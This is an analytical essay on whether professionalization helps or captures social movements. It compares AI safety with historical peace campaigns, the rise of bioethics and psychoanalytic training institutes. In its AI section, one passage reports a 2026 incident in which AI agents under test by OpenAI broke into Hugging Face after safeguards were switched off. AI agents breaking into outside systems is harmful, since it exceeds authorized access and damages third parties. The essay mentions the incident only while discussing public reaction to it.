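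One advocate argued in 2026 that the veto had discredited the moderate strategy, because if companies would fight even this bill, the field had nothing to gain by staying agreeable. The advocate wanted the field to build a mass movement instead, learning from experienced organizers and working with unions, churches and people worried about the power of billionaires. The model was a new coalition in Pittsburgh, which included two unions of about a thousand people each. The movement would demand public control of AI development, an international treaty, and regulation as strict as that for nuclear weapons.

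Leicht's warnings about a movement's credibility and focus apply to this plan. The veto is also weaker evidence than the advocate supposed. A majority of legislators voted for the moderate bill, and one governor's decision does not show that every such bill will fail. It is unclear why companies that defeated a mild bill would find a much stricter one harder to defeat, unless the movement could put a new kind of pressure on politicians.

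Piven and Cloward's work only partly supports this argument. They thought movements won by disrupting something that powerful people needed, and a coalition of organizations that holds marches and meets senators does not necessarily do that. The researchers and engineers who build AI systems are best placed to disrupt AI development, because companies would struggle to replace them if they refused to work. Many of the people in AI safety with that power work for the companies the movement would be trying to restrain.

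## The case that the outcome depends on conditions

The donors who paid for civil rights work in the 1960s helped the moderate groups survive and also tilted the movement toward them. Their grants are therefore evidence for both the influence view and the capture view. On the conditional view, professionalization can have either effect, depending on a movement's circumstances. The most important are who pays its specialists, who grants their credentials, and whether the movement still has critics outside the institutions that employ those specialists.

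### Zald and Ash's reply to Michels

In 1963 Mayer Zald, later McCarthy's co-author, led a seminar on social movements that spent several sessions on the limits of Michels's iron law. Zald thought the final exam answer of one student, Roberta Ash (later Garner), could become an article, which the two published in 1966. Garner and Zald (2012) tell this story in *Now We Are Almost Fifty!* and list the outcomes the class had considered. An organization might decline or vanish, but it might also grow, split, merge with another, turn more radical or become more democratic.

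Michels had looked mainly inside organizations, and Zald and Ash added outside pressures. Public sympathy for a cause rises and falls, rival groups compete for the same supporters, and an organization may win or lose its main fight. Leaders and factions respond to these pressures in different ways.

These pressures can reverse Michels's prediction even if he was right about officials' motives. Suppose a cautious group starts losing members to a bolder rival. Its officials want above all to keep the organization alive, as Michels said they would, but now it has to become bolder to survive.

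Some organizations have not followed the iron law. Kleidman cites a 1956 study of the American printers' union, which remained democratic and whose ordinary members stayed active. He also cites a 1977 study by Craig Jenkins in which paid leaders were more radical than the volunteers. Verta Taylor's research on American feminism, which a University of Wisconsin–Madison reading guide summarizes, shows how much timing can matter. Taylor used archives and interviews with 57 women who had been active between 1945 and the 1960s, when the movement had little public support. Small, centralized and exclusive groups kept the movement going until it revived in the 1960s. Their exclusiveness helped to preserve the cause in those years, though it would have been a handicap in a mass campaign.

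### Three American peace campaigns

Kleidman's own study compared the organizations behind three campaigns. The Emergency Peace Campaign (1936–37) tried to keep the United States neutral as another world war approached. The test ban campaign (1957–63) opposed nuclear tests in the atmosphere, mainly through the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE. The freeze campaign (1979–86) called for a halt to the nuclear arms race. Kleidman read the organizations' papers, interviewed people who had worked in them, and drew on experience as a freeze activist.

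The campaigns make a useful comparison because they began in similar ways. Each time, staff from existing peace groups launched a new organization when the public was afraid and politicians disagreed about what to do. But staff treated volunteers very differently in each campaign.

In the 1930s campaign, the paid staff mostly did the work themselves. Wealthy Quaker families supplied most of the budget of almost $2 million a year in 1984 dollars, which paid for 200 staff to lobby Congress, handle publicity and organize speaking tours. The campaign had almost 1,700 local chapters, but most consisted of one or two people who helped with meetings that the national office had planned. Its leaders were in a hurry, and the pacifist groups behind it did not want to create a lasting rival. All the chapters closed when the national office did. Many of the staff were almost volunteers, since they worked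 for subsistence wages and expected to return to ordinary jobs.

SANE's founders also planned a small lobbying organization, and it never had more than 12 paid staff. But news about the dangers of radioactive fallout led local activists to form 175 chapters. Kleidman thinks the peace groups of the 1950s were too weak to control the campaign tightly, which left volunteers room to take part. SANE's staff later drove some of them away. When members of Congress accused the organization of Communist ties, many volunteers thought its leaders gave in too easily, and some quit. New rules also reduced the chapters' independence.

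The freeze campaign's staff aimed to recruit and support volunteers. In 1980 Randy Kehler, who worked for a peace center in western Massachusetts, ran a local referendum on the freeze that passed in 59 of 62 towns. Volunteers copied the tactic in their own communities, and the national staff sent them materials, ran workshops and employed traveling organizers. The campaign grew to 1,800 chapters with at least 45,000 active volunteers, supported by about 80 paid staff at all levels. Then leading Democrats took up the proposal, and the national office shifted money and attention to Washington. Sympathetic critics said the office had let politicians take over the campaign. Donations fell sharply after Ronald Reagan's re-election in 1984, though many local groups survived.

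Outside money replaced volunteers in one campaign and supported them in another. Kleidman attributes part of the difference to the staff's beliefs. Some freeze organizers had come out of the movements of the 1960s, which highly valued ordinary people taking part. The later campaigns also did not decline as Michels would have predicted. Their national offices had too little control over the chapters and could not get them to contribute enough money when outside donations fell.

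The study is good evidence that professional staff have no single effect, but much weaker evidence about which conditions are decisive. Kleidman chose the three campaigns because they were all high points of the same movement. Kleidman mainly examined how much volunteers did, rather than whether a campaign kept its aims or achieved them, and left it to later research to work out when each pattern occurs.

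That gap is a problem for the conditional view in general. Anyone can explain an outcome afterwards by pointing to the circumstances, but a theory that would fit any outcome can't predict which one will happen. To make the view useful, its proponents have to name the conditions in advance and then look for cases where those conditions didn't matter.

### Why history is weak evidence here

Few movements have professionalized and also left good records, and those few differ from one another in dozens of ways. It is also impossible to observe what would have happened otherwise. For example, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a limited test ban treaty in 1963, after SANE had campaigned for six years, but they had their own reasons to sign, so it is hard to know whether the campaign made a difference.

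The sample is also skewed toward famous movements that lasted, and groups with paid staff are more likely to last and to keep archives. Imagine 100 movements, of which 50 professionalize. Thirty of those survive, but only 10 of the other 50 do. If half the survivors in each group drift from their original aims, 15 professionalized movements will have drifted and only 5 others, even though the rate of drift is the same in both groups of survivors.

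Among the movements that survived, those that professionalized drift no more often than the rest. They make up 30 of the 40 survivors and 15 of the 20 known cases of drift, which is three quarters of each. A historian who collected only the cases of drift would find mostly professionalized movements, and might conclude that hiring staff corrupts a movement when most survivors of any kind are professionalized.

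Founders deciding whether to hire staff should also count the movements that died. In the example, a professionalized movement has a 30 percent chance of surviving with its aims intact and a 30 percent chance of surviving but drifting. For a movement that doesn't professionalize, both chances are 10 percent. Whether hiring staff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a drifting movement does. It may hold on to the donors, the name and the official contacts, whereas a movement that dies leaves room for a successor. Even these figures would not prove that hiring staff helped movements survive, because movements that are already strong can more easily afford staff.

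The example assumes equal rates of drift, but nobody knows the real rates. It shows only that a list of famous movements that drifted can't settle the question. Bioethics, psychoanalysis and the other four movements compared with AI safety all lasted long enough to attract historians, so counting how many of them drifted would prove little.

Evidence from within a single movement is more useful. The order of events can rule out some explanations, as when Jenkins and Eckert found that civil rights protest had grown before the grants did. Comparing branches of the same movement that had different employers or donors also helps, since the branches started with much the same beliefs.

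### How AI safety differs

Even good evidence about older movements might not apply to AI safety, partly because of who employs its specialists. The peace campaigns drew their leaders from peace groups, not weapons manufacturers, whereas many AI safety researchers work for the companies whose systems worry them.

In late 2025 MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Its *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* reports that only people inside the leading AI companies can study how to add safety measures to a commercial model without making it worse at other tasks. These companies mostly fill such jobs with their own engineers.

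In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, the career advice group 80,000 Hours defends taking safety jobs at these companies. It argues that some roles reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it, and that the companies' resources may help people do better work. Employees might also be able to warn the public at a critical moment. The essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me* doubts that they could, because companies are likely to share the most important information only with senior staff, and because an employee gets only one chance to give a warning, which has to be clear.

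Safety staff are also a small minority at these companies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) suggested that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. People so outnumbered by colleagues with other priorities seem especially likely to adopt their employer's outlook.

The other two conditions look mixed. AI safety has no outside body that grants credentials. Employers told MATS Research that they learn more from a trusted colleague's recommendation than from credentials, interviews or even publications, so people already in the field largely decide who joins it. There are many outside critics, but they are divided. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes little cohesion among Hollywood writers striking over AI, communities protesting against data centers and researchers worried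 about superhuman machines.

AI also changes faster than professions usually do. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS Research that their way of working had completely changed in three years. A profession can take longer than that to agree on a training course, so the course may be out of date by the time people trust it. Professionals also help a movement last, but that would matter less if the important decisions about AI came within a few years.

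Finally, much of the harm feared from AI lies in the future, whereas SANE could point to fallout from tests that had already taken place. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes some risks from AI as already causing documented harm and others as uncertain but possibly severe. It warns that AI's abilities are growing quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. This makes it harder to tell whether a specialist who has become less worried has learned something or has been captured.

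Someone who has spent most of a career campaigning on climate change drew up a similar list of differences in 2026. *Notes from the other existential risk* offers AI safety five lessons from the climate movement and then explains where the comparison breaks down:

- The world has billions of emitters of greenhouse gases but only a handful of leading AI developers, and perhaps a dozen states that matter. This might make AI easier to control.
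- AI's possible benefits are very large, and its developers actively pursue them. The campaigner remarks that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer.
- Climate scientists had years to build a consensus that reassured policymakers, and AI safety may not have that long.

The small number of AI developers gives regulators fewer companies to watch, but it also gives specialists fewer employers, so a researcher who offends two or three of them may have few places left to go. Fossil fuels heated homes and powered most of modern industry, so the point about benefits is overstated. A better contrast is that climate campaigners could eventually offer solar and wind power as substitutes, while people who want to slow AI have no obvious replacement for the benefits expected from it.

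In the essay, the campaigner also doubts that a disaster would settle the argument. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After the initial shock, the campaigner saw people reply that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards for the test. The campaigner expected attention to fade unless a broader movement kept up the pressure.

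Such a movement could also lead to what Leicht feared, a drift into other complaints about AI. In an Anthropic survey that the essay cites, 64 percent of people were concerned about losing jobs to AI, and 27 percent were concerned about AI systems going rogue, the least common concern.

### What the three views predict

The three views make different predictions about earlier movements. The cases hardest to reconcile with the conditional view would be a branch that had independent funding and active outside critics but drifted as far from its aims as a dependent one, or a dependent branch that kept its aims and its critics.

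| | Influence view | Capture view | Conditional view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Founding culture** | The founders' main questions survive in courses, journals and institutions, and newcomers add skills. | Employers' priorities and habits replace the founders' questions. | The founders' questions survive where training and hiring are independent of the employers whose work is in dispute. |
| **Dissent** | Specialists still object, and officials take them more seriously. | Specialists object less in public, and those who persist lose jobs or access. | Specialists keep objecting where they have secure posts or several possible funders, and where outside critics remain active. |
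| **Original aims** | The aims stay the same or change in response to evidence, and the movement gets closer to them. | The aims shrink to what employers, funders or officials will accept. | Branches of the same movement diverge, and those that depend on one employer or funder drift furthest. |

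## Do the founders' questions survive? Bioethics after the theologians

Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and biology. In the United States in the 1960s, theologians and scientists argued about what human beings are and whether anyone should try to redesign them. Many of today's bioethicists work with hospital committees and research boards, where they are more likely to ask whether a patient understood a consent form. This change may be progress, because the profession turned broad worries into rules that protect people, but the profession may also have replaced its founders' questions with ones its clients could use.

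### From theologians to government commissions

Around 1960 some scientists believed they would soon be able to clone people, alter human genes and conceive babies in test tubes. A few had ambitious plans. The geneticist Hermann Muller, for example, wanted couples to use sperm from outstanding men to improve the species. The sociologist John Evans writes in *The Social Context of Religion in the Jurisdictions of Bioethics* that the public then regarded theologians as the authorities on such questions. No government commission existed to advise on these matters, so theologians and scientists both addressed the public.

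The theologians disagreed with one another. Joseph Fletcher, an Episcopal priest, thought that rational control made people human, and that planned reproduction was therefore more human than reproduction left to chance. Paul Ramsey, a Methodist who taught at Princeton, attacked the idea of designing descendants in *Fabricated Man* (1970). But both were arguing about what medicine and science should be for.

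Foundations soon funded permanent centers for these debates. In 1969 the philosopher Daniel Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin founded the Hastings Center in New York State, with early support from the Rockefeller Foundation. The Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which opened at Georgetown University in 1971. Muehlhauser notes that within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students.

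A scandal then brought in the government. In 1972 the press revealed that federal doctors had spent forty years observing syphilis in poor Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, and had kept effective treatment from them. Congress responded in 1974 by creating the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects. Its eleven members included Karen Lebacqz, who taught Christian ethics, and Albert Jonsen, a former Jesuit priest. In *The Belmont Report* (1979), the commission set out three principles for research on people:

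- Respect for persons means letting people make their own decisions and protecting those who cannot. In practice, researchers need a volunteer's informed consent.
- Beneficence means avoiding harm and doing as much good as possible, so researchers have to weigh a study's risks against its benefits.
- Justice means sharing burdens and benefits fairly. Researchers should not choose prisoners or poor patients just because they are easy to recruit.

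The report's main author, Tom Beauchamp, worked at the Kennedy Institute. He and James Childress, a scholar of religious ethics, also wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook that sets out four principles: autonomy, beneficence, justice and non-maleficence (the duty not to harm). This approach became known as principlism.

### Evans's explanation

Evans distinguishes "thick" debates, which are about ends, from "thin" debates, which are about means. In a thick debate, people ask whether society should use genetics to cure disease, save money or perfect the species. In a thin debate, they take one of these goals for granted and ask whether a technique achieves it. Evans thinks bioethics moved from thick debate to thin.

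The language changed first. By the early 1970s many theologians had stopped using openly religious terms because they wanted secular colleagues to understand and accept them. They still asked what a human being is and what medicine is for, so in Evans's account the debate about ends continued despite the loss of religious language.

The more important change was in the audience. Government commissions, research boards and eventually hospitals began to want ethical advice. Members of a research board have to approve or reject an experiment and cannot reopen the question of what a person is each time, so they want rules they can apply to many cases. In *A Sociological Account of the Growth of Principlism*, Evans (2000) adds that people far from a case should be able to understand and check the decision. Four short principles make that easier.

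Officials in a democracy also need to show that they are not imposing one group's values. Beauchamp and Childress presented their principles as part of a morality everyone shares, which suited this need. A debate about ends would have exposed how much people disagreed.

After the government wrote the Belmont principles into its research rules, a university that ignored them could lose its federal funding. A theologian on a research board could still ask whether these were the right principles, but the board had no power to change them. The theologian James Gustafson complained in the late 1970s that religious ethicists were taking on problems that scientists had already defined. He compared deciding when to turn off one patient's respirator to deciding whether carpenters' helpers in Kansas City should earn $8.20 or $8.55 an hour.

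Evans divides bioethics into research oversight, hospital consultation, public policy and a wider cultural debate, and he does not claim that debate about ends vanished from all four. Theologians are rare in the first two, and in policy work they become less common as the work gets closer to actual decisions. They can still take part in the cultural debate, where the aim is to persuade the public.

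### The debate over human genetic engineering

Evans tested this explanation on the debate over altering human genes. His early summary of the research behind *Playing God?* describes a systematic analysis of publications from 1958 to 1995, along with documents and interviews from a government commission and a United Methodist Church commission. The book, published in 2002, divides the debate into four periods with roughly equal numbers of publications. Evans analyzed citations because they show which other writers an author is drawing on or answering.

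He found that scientists dominated the debate until the mid-1960s, when theologians began to challenge the scientists' goals. The theologians alarmed the public, and legislators considered restricting some genetic research. Scientists then narrowed their claims, saying they only wanted to relieve suffering, and lobbied for advisory commissions instead of regulation. Bioethicists came to fill these commissions. By the 1980s the debate was mostly about which techniques best served a few accepted principles.

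The change also pushed aside some secular arguments, such as the claim that certain acts are wrong whatever their consequences. A decline in religious belief among Americans would not explain this. Evans instead points to the government's growing role as a source of money and legitimacy for bioethics.

Evans's best-known example began in 1980, when the leaders of Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organizations wrote to President Carter about genetic engineering. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Gene splicing*, they asked who would decide what was good for humanity, and said their questions concerned "the fundamental nature of human life". The President's Commission, a new federal ethics commission, took up the subject and published *Splicing Life* (1982). Evans argues that the commission turned the religious worry about "playing God" into a worry about safety. He calls this "transmutation",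 which means taking a minor part of an idea because it fits an accepted principle and treating that part as the whole.

*Splicing Life* supports this only in part. The President's Commission did treat "playing God" mainly as a reminder to use great powers carefully. It found no ethical principle that ruled out the treatments then planned, and compared gene therapy on a patient's body cells to an organ transplant. But it recognized that weighing risks against benefits makes little sense to people who think genetic manipulation is wrong in itself. It wanted especially close scrutiny of changes that children would inherit, and warned that enhancing healthy people could lead to attempts to "perfect" human beings.

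Theologians also contributed to the result. The commission had asked the three organizations to appoint scholars to explain their religious objections. According to the commission, these scholars said that humans share in God's work of creation and should use genetic knowledge responsibly, and they did not ask for a ban.

Many other religious leaders did want one. In June 1983 the Washington Post's *Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes* reported that about 75 people, most of them religious leaders, had signed a resolution against all human genetic engineering, even to cure disease. Christianity Today's *Diverse Christian Leaders Unite against Genetic Engineering* described a narrower demand, a ban on genetic changes that people could pass on to their children. The signers ranged from Jerry Falwell, a leader of the religious right, to Jim Wallis, a prominent evangelical on the left.

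Evans later argued that this kind of activism grew because the profession had left religious believers out. According to a Commonweal review of his 2012 book, activists began competing with bioethicists to advise on public policy, and advice on subjects such as embryonic stem cells became more partisan. On this account, the founders' questions had moved into politics. But abortion had already divided American politics along religious lines, so these fights might have happened anyway.

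The citation study has a more serious weakness. Wolpe (2003), in a review of *Playing God?*, called the book excellent but objected to how Evans classified the writers he studied. By Wolpe's account, Evans did not count people as bioethicists if they argued about ends. That excluded Ramsey and Fletcher, whom most bioethicists regard as founders of their field. If so, the finding that bioethicists argue about means is partly true by definition. The objection weakens the finding that debate as a whole became thinner less, because that finding does not depend on how the writers are classified.

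Wolpe, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, also pointed out that his colleagues constantly debate ultimate goals in journals, at conferences and on television. Another reviewer of *Playing God?*, the philosopher Juho Ritola, observed that if "playing God" covers any interference with nature, people do it every day, and if it means doing something supernatural, they never can. An argument may therefore disappear from official reports because nobody can state it clearly, and not only because officials find it inconvenient.

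A later commission also counts against a strict version of Evans's theory, in which a government audience makes debate about ends impossible. In 2001 President George W. Bush chose Leon Kass, a critic of human cloning, to lead a new bioethics council, which openly discussed human dignity and the purposes of medicine. But many liberals attacked the council as partisan, which fits Evans's view that it is hard for an official body to debate ends and still claim to represent everyone.

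### Baker's account of a vacuum

The philosopher and historian Robert Baker tells a different story, in which doctors were the ones who lost authority. In a 2013 history that Muehlhauser quotes at length, Baker asks why American medicine lost control of medical ethics. New technologies cannot be the whole answer, because Europe had them too.

Baker blames the American Medical Association, which from 1903 until the 1970s left each doctor to interpret its ethical standards by conscience and avoided authoritative rulings. When scandals and new machines raised questions that doctors could not settle by individual conscience, judges and officials had to turn instead to a mixed group of former theologians, philosophers, lawyers and others, who became known as bioethicists.

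European medical societies kept their authority. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities, and bioethicists played no major part. In Britain the National Health Service limited kidney dialysis to younger patients without announcing the policy. Older patients therefore had little chance to object, which shows what the public can lose when doctors keep control.

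The spread of required ethics courses in medical schools supports Baker's account. In 1972, 94 of 102 American medical schools replied to a survey, and none of the 94 required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of schools required one in the first two years of study. Beauchamp and Childress's textbook was available when the schools needed one, so a generation of doctors learned its four principles.

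Hospital ethics committees spread quickly too. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court recommended that an ethics committee review the prognosis of Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a coma whose parents wanted to turn off her respirator. A 1983 survey of more than 400 hospitals with over 200 beds found committees in only 4.3 percent. Baker reports that the figure reached 60 percent in 1985, after the President's Commission published a model law for setting up committees. *Emotional Responses in Clinical Ethics Consultation Decision-Making* gives a slower rise, from 1 percent in 1982 to 60 percent in 1987. The exact speed is uncertain, but both accounts describe a large increase within five years.

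Baker and Evans can both be right. Baker explains why doctors lost authority over medical ethics, and Evans explains why theologians did not keep it. They also have different founding questions in mind, and whether those questions survived depends on which ones the founders were asking. Bioethics gave far more attention than organized medicine had to who should get dialysis and when to turn off a respirator, but the committees were never likely to answer the question of what human beings should become.

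### What the principles gave patients and volunteers

The best defence of the principles is that people can share them without sharing a religion. A Catholic and an atheist may disagree about why human life matters and still agree that researchers should not experiment on people without their consent. Wolpe thinks a liberal democracy should debate ultimate ends in newspapers and churches, but probably not in official commissions. Evans partly agrees, since he does not want a theological idea of autonomy in government rules unless most citizens hold it. But he complains that nobody has checked whether the public would choose the four principles.

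Research volunteers gained protection that did not depend on a researcher's conscience. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to treat an inherited blood disease by adding genes to patients' bone marrow cells. The university's review board refused because it wanted more animal research first. Cline went ahead with one patient in Israel and one in Italy. The treatment apparently neither helped nor harmed them, but the National Institutes of Health later withdrew some of his funding.

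The review board had asked a thin question, whether the treatment was ready to try on people. That was the right question for the two patients, and a debate about humanity's future would not have protected them better. But answering it could not settle whether people should ever alter the genes their children inherit. Boards that review one experiment at a time can approve every step toward such a future without anyone having discussed it as a whole.

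Patients gained a firmer right to refuse treatment than they had under older medical ethics, which put more weight on the doctor's judgment of what was best. *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists* (Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala, 2024) reports that 95 percent of the 200 scholars who answered its survey agreed that patients should be able to refuse treatment that would help them.

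Some theologians think bioethics gave up too much. In *Can Bioethics be done without Theology?*, Charles Camosy of Fordham University complained that none of the papers at the profession's annual meeting had made an explicitly theological argument. A reader replied that he had presented one himself, and Camosy apologized but called it an exception. Other readers argued that claims about God need evidence before they can guide medicine. Camosy answered that secular theories also start from premises they cannot prove, such as the utilitarian rule that everyone's interests count equally. His point about philosophy is fair, but it does not explain how a committee whose members start from different premises could reach a decision.

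### Certification

Bioethics became a recognized occupation long before it had a credential. Three associations merged in 1998 to form the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, and certification of the consultants who advise on hospital cases began in 2018. The society's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program* aims to confirm "basic competence" through an exam, and candidates also need practical experience.

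According to *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program* (2023), only 779 of more than 27,000 consultants had earned the certificate by June 2023. Some hospitals had begun to list it as preferred in job advertisements. In *One Letter Apart*, Ellen Fox counted 1,010 people in the program's public directory in August 2026. Fox also found a rival certificate that has almost the same initials and requires no practical experience. Clinical ethics consultants have no licensing board of their own, so employers have to decide which certificate to trust.

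Certification came too late to cause the change that Evans describes, but it could help preserve it. The exam is based on an analysis of what consultants do, so it rewards people who can do the existing job well. That makes sense for patients who need advice now, but it gives candidates little reason to study whether the job should be different.

### Bioethicists and the public

If bioethicists speak for values that everyone shares, it matters who they are and whether the public agrees with them. Pierson and colleagues (2024), in *Bioethicists Today*, surveyed 824 American bioethicists, nearly half of those they contacted. BioEdge's *How liberal are American bioethicists?* quotes their comparison with American adults:

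| | Bioethicists | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 87% | 25% |
| Member of an organized religion | just under half | more than three quarters |
| Protestant | 15% | 47% |
| Catholic | 14% | 21% |
| Jewish | 14% | 2.5% |
| Atheist | 18% | 3% |

On some subjects bioethicists also disagree with the public. In the survey, 87 percent of bioethicists thought abortion was ethically permissible. Gregg (2024), in *Bioethics Should Not Seek to Reflect Public Opinion*, cites figures showing that 7 percent of Americans called abortion morally acceptable in all cases and 24 percent in most. The questions differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Most bioethicists opposed paying people for their organs, while half the public supported it. Bioethicists' views on doctors helping patients to die were close to the public's.

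Disagreement does not show that the bioethicists are wrong. Pierson told Kusterbeck, a health care journalist, that years of study might have changed their minds, or the field might attract people who already held these views. Gregg thinks experts should sometimes disagree with a less informed public. This is reasonable where the disagreement depends on medical facts, but much less so where it depends on religion. In the survey by Räsänen and colleagues, 60.5 percent of theists but 10 percent of atheists rejected the claim that abortion is permissible. For euthanasia at a patient's request, the figures were 75 percent and 3.7 percent. Expertise in bioethics had evidently not led the two groups to agree, so the field's answers depend partly on who joins it.

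Pierson's sample consisted mainly of academics. In a commentary published beside Gregg's, the physician Bernard Lo pointed out that the sample left out many hospital consultants, including some who work for religious institutions. The profession as a whole may therefore be more religious than the people surveyed.

The survey also shows a trace of the founders' debate. About 82 percent of respondents accepted choosing embryos to avoid somewhat painful medical conditions, but only 22 percent accepted choosing them for traits such as height or eye color. This gap suggests that the profession still cares about ends and that most of its members have an opinion about what reproductive medicine is for, even if their committees seldom discuss it.

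### What would settle the dispute

Some founders helped change their own culture. Jonsen and Lebacqz served on the commission that produced the Belmont principles, and Childress co-wrote the textbook that spread them. Hospitals and companies had not paid for this change. The Kennedy Institute relied largely on foundation money when its scholars did this work, though bioethicists' later dependence on companies and hospitals raises separate problems. The change is awkward for the conditional view, which expects independent funding to protect a movement's original questions. In bioethics, the audience seems to have mattered at least as much as the source of the money.

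A better citation study would sort authors by training and employer before looking at how they argued. It could then compare what the same people wrote before, during and after their time on a commission. If they argued about means in official reports and returned to ends in their own books, Evans would be right about the audience and Wolpe right that the profession had not forgotten the larger questions.

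Europe is another test case. If official bodies in Britain and the Netherlands also stopped debating ends, even though doctors kept their authority there, the rise of an American bioethics profession cannot be the main cause.

Neither study would show whether the newer questions are better. To test that, researchers could give the same difficult cases to two sets of hospital committees, one using the four principles and the other beginning with a discussion of what medicine is for. If both reached similar decisions, patients would have lost little when the theologians left. If they differed, patients and their families could say which decisions they preferred.

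## Do credentials open a closed movement? Psychoanalysis

Bioethicists worked in hospitals for decades before anyone certified them, but psychoanalysts set up formal training within twenty years of their first meetings, while their founder could still influence it. Psychoanalysis is a theory of the mind and a treatment based on it, in which patients say whatever occurs to them and the analyst looks for the unconscious wishes and conflicts behind their words. Its history shows how standards can affect an insular movement. A credential might let strangers join on merit, without first befriending the founders, but it might also let the founders choose successors who agree with them and keep everyone else out.

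### From Freud's apartment to a secret committee

Freud's first followers needed no qualifications. In a 1914 history of the movement, republished online by Classics in the History of Psychology, he recalls that young doctors began meeting at his home in 1902 to learn psychoanalysis, and that writers and artists came too. Otto Rank, a graduate of a technical school, joined after showing the group an impressive manuscript and became its secretary. The members quarreled over who had discovered what, and Freud never managed to make them friends.

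By 1910 the movement had spread to several countries, and Freud wanted an official organization. He expected people to misuse psychoanalysis once it became popular, and thought someone should have the authority to declare "this is not psychoanalysis". Local societies would train doctors and vouch for them. This is the usual argument for a credential, since patients can't easily tell a competent therapist from an impostor.

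Freud also wanted the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung to lead the new International Psychoanalytical Association (IPA) and inherit his authority. The Vienna members fiercely opposed the plan, and one of them, Alfred Adler, feared censorship. They gave in once the others agreed that each president would serve for two years and that the headquarters would move with each new president.

Adler and Jung had both left the movement by 1914. Each gave sexual drives a smaller role in mental illness than Freud did. Freud forced Adler off the staff of its journal in 1911, and Adler founded a rival society. Jung won re-election as president in 1913, although two fifths of those present refused to support him. He resigned the next year.

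Freud said that he did not want to refute his rivals' theories, only to stop them from using the name psychoanalysis. That was a fairly modest demand, and Adler went on to build his own school. But Freud also explained his rivals' departures in a way that left little room for honest disagreement. He had seen patients accept a painful truth in analysis and later reject it, and he concluded that analysts could do the same. He admitted that analysis was poorly suited to argument, because it requires the other person's consent and puts one person above the other, but he used it anyway, promising to do so sparingly.

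In 1912, while Jung was still president, the Welsh doctor Ernest Jones proposed a secret committee of loyal followers to protect Freud's work. Freud gave each member an engraved Greek stone, which they wore in gold rings. They promised to consult one another before publishing anything that departed from the basic theory. Even this group broke up in 1924 in a dispute involving two members, Rank and Sándor Ferenczi, though the others soon revived it with Freud's daughter Anna in Rank's place.

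### The Berlin model

Two men from the committee, Karl Abraham and Max Eitingon, helped found the first training institute, which opened in Berlin in 1920. The DPG's *Bericht zur Tagung „100 Years of Psychoanalytic Training (1920-2020)“* (2020), a conference report from a German psychoanalytic society, describes Abraham as the institute's intellectual leader and Eitingon as its organizer and patron. Candidates underwent their own analysis (the "training analysis"), attended seminars, and treated patients under supervision. This three-part training is still known as the Eitingon model.

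The training analysis had a sensible purpose. If unconscious conflicts can distort what people notice, an analyst who has never examined their own may misread patients. Supervision also gave a beginner's patients some protection, because a more experienced analyst followed the case.

Historians disagree about what else the system was for. Tardits, in *The Berlin Model*, emphasizes the need to train many therapists, and reports Eitingon's admission that the institute was organized "on the Prussian model". The German analyst Johannes Cremerius thought that after 1920 the movement's leaders turned the training analysis from a way of teaching beginners into a political tool. *The unconscious sibling rivalry in psychoanalytic institutions* (Reghintovschi, 2025) summarizes Cremerius's account, in which a few senior analysts ran the Berlin institute without consulting its members. They chose each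 candidate's analyst and relied on that analyst's recommendation when deciding whether the candidate could move on or graduate. These accounts are compatible, since a system designed to train people quickly can also give a lot of power to whoever runs it.

Other countries copied the model. In 1925 Eitingon and Jones helped set up an international committee to write training guidelines. The British Psychoanalytical Society's *Ernest Jones plays central role* says the committee's main difficulty was whether to admit "lay analysts", people without medical training. Freud and Ferenczi wanted to admit them, while several American and German members did not.

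### How training analysts chose their successors

An ordinary graduate of an institute could treat patients, but only a training analyst could analyze candidates. Kirsner's *Life Among the Analysts* describes the American rules of the 1990s. To become a training analyst, a graduate had to wait at least five years, spend most of their working time practicing analysis, and help to teach and run the institute. The institute then chose among those who qualified. These rules kept out most full-time teachers and researchers. Existing training analysts dominated the institutes, so they largely chose their own successors.

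Candidates spent several hours a week, often for years, telling a training analyst their most private thoughts. At many institutes, the same analyst also reported on whether they were fit to graduate. A candidate who came to think the institute's theory of depression was wrong could damage their career by saying so during analysis, but hiding it would spoil the analysis, which depends on saying everything. A critic writing for The Site, a British psychoanalytic organization, calls it scandalous for an analyst to help judge a trainee's readiness, because trainees will try to fit in with what the analyst wants.

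Many institutes stopped asking for these reports. But Reghintovschi cites the psychoanalyst Otto Kernberg's observation that candidates at "nonreporting" institutes still feel that their analyst is extremely powerful, because the analyst remains a senior member of the faculty.

The dependence continued after graduation. Most analysts worked in private practice and relied on senior colleagues for many of their referrals. Kirsner thinks debates were often mild because an outspoken analyst could lose these referrals. Training analysts also had the largest practices, partly because every candidate had to see one of them. Analysts therefore had financial reasons to want the position and to stay on good terms with those who awarded it.

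Institutes could also use psychoanalytic theory to dismiss criticism as a symptom. Reghintovschi collects examples from the movement's early disputes. One writer attributed Rank's new ideas to a regression to the "anal-sadistic phase", a stage of early childhood in Freud's theory. Another called Jung's idea of libido a product of "anal erotism". Training analysts could interpret a candidate's complaint about the institute as Oedipal rebellion, a leftover of childhood rivalry with the father.

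Such an interpretation might be true, since people do sometimes attack their teachers for personal reasons, but it can't show whether the criticism is correct. If the candidate denies the motive, the analyst can treat the denial as more resistance, so nothing the candidate says counts against the interpretation.

### Kirsner's study of four institutes

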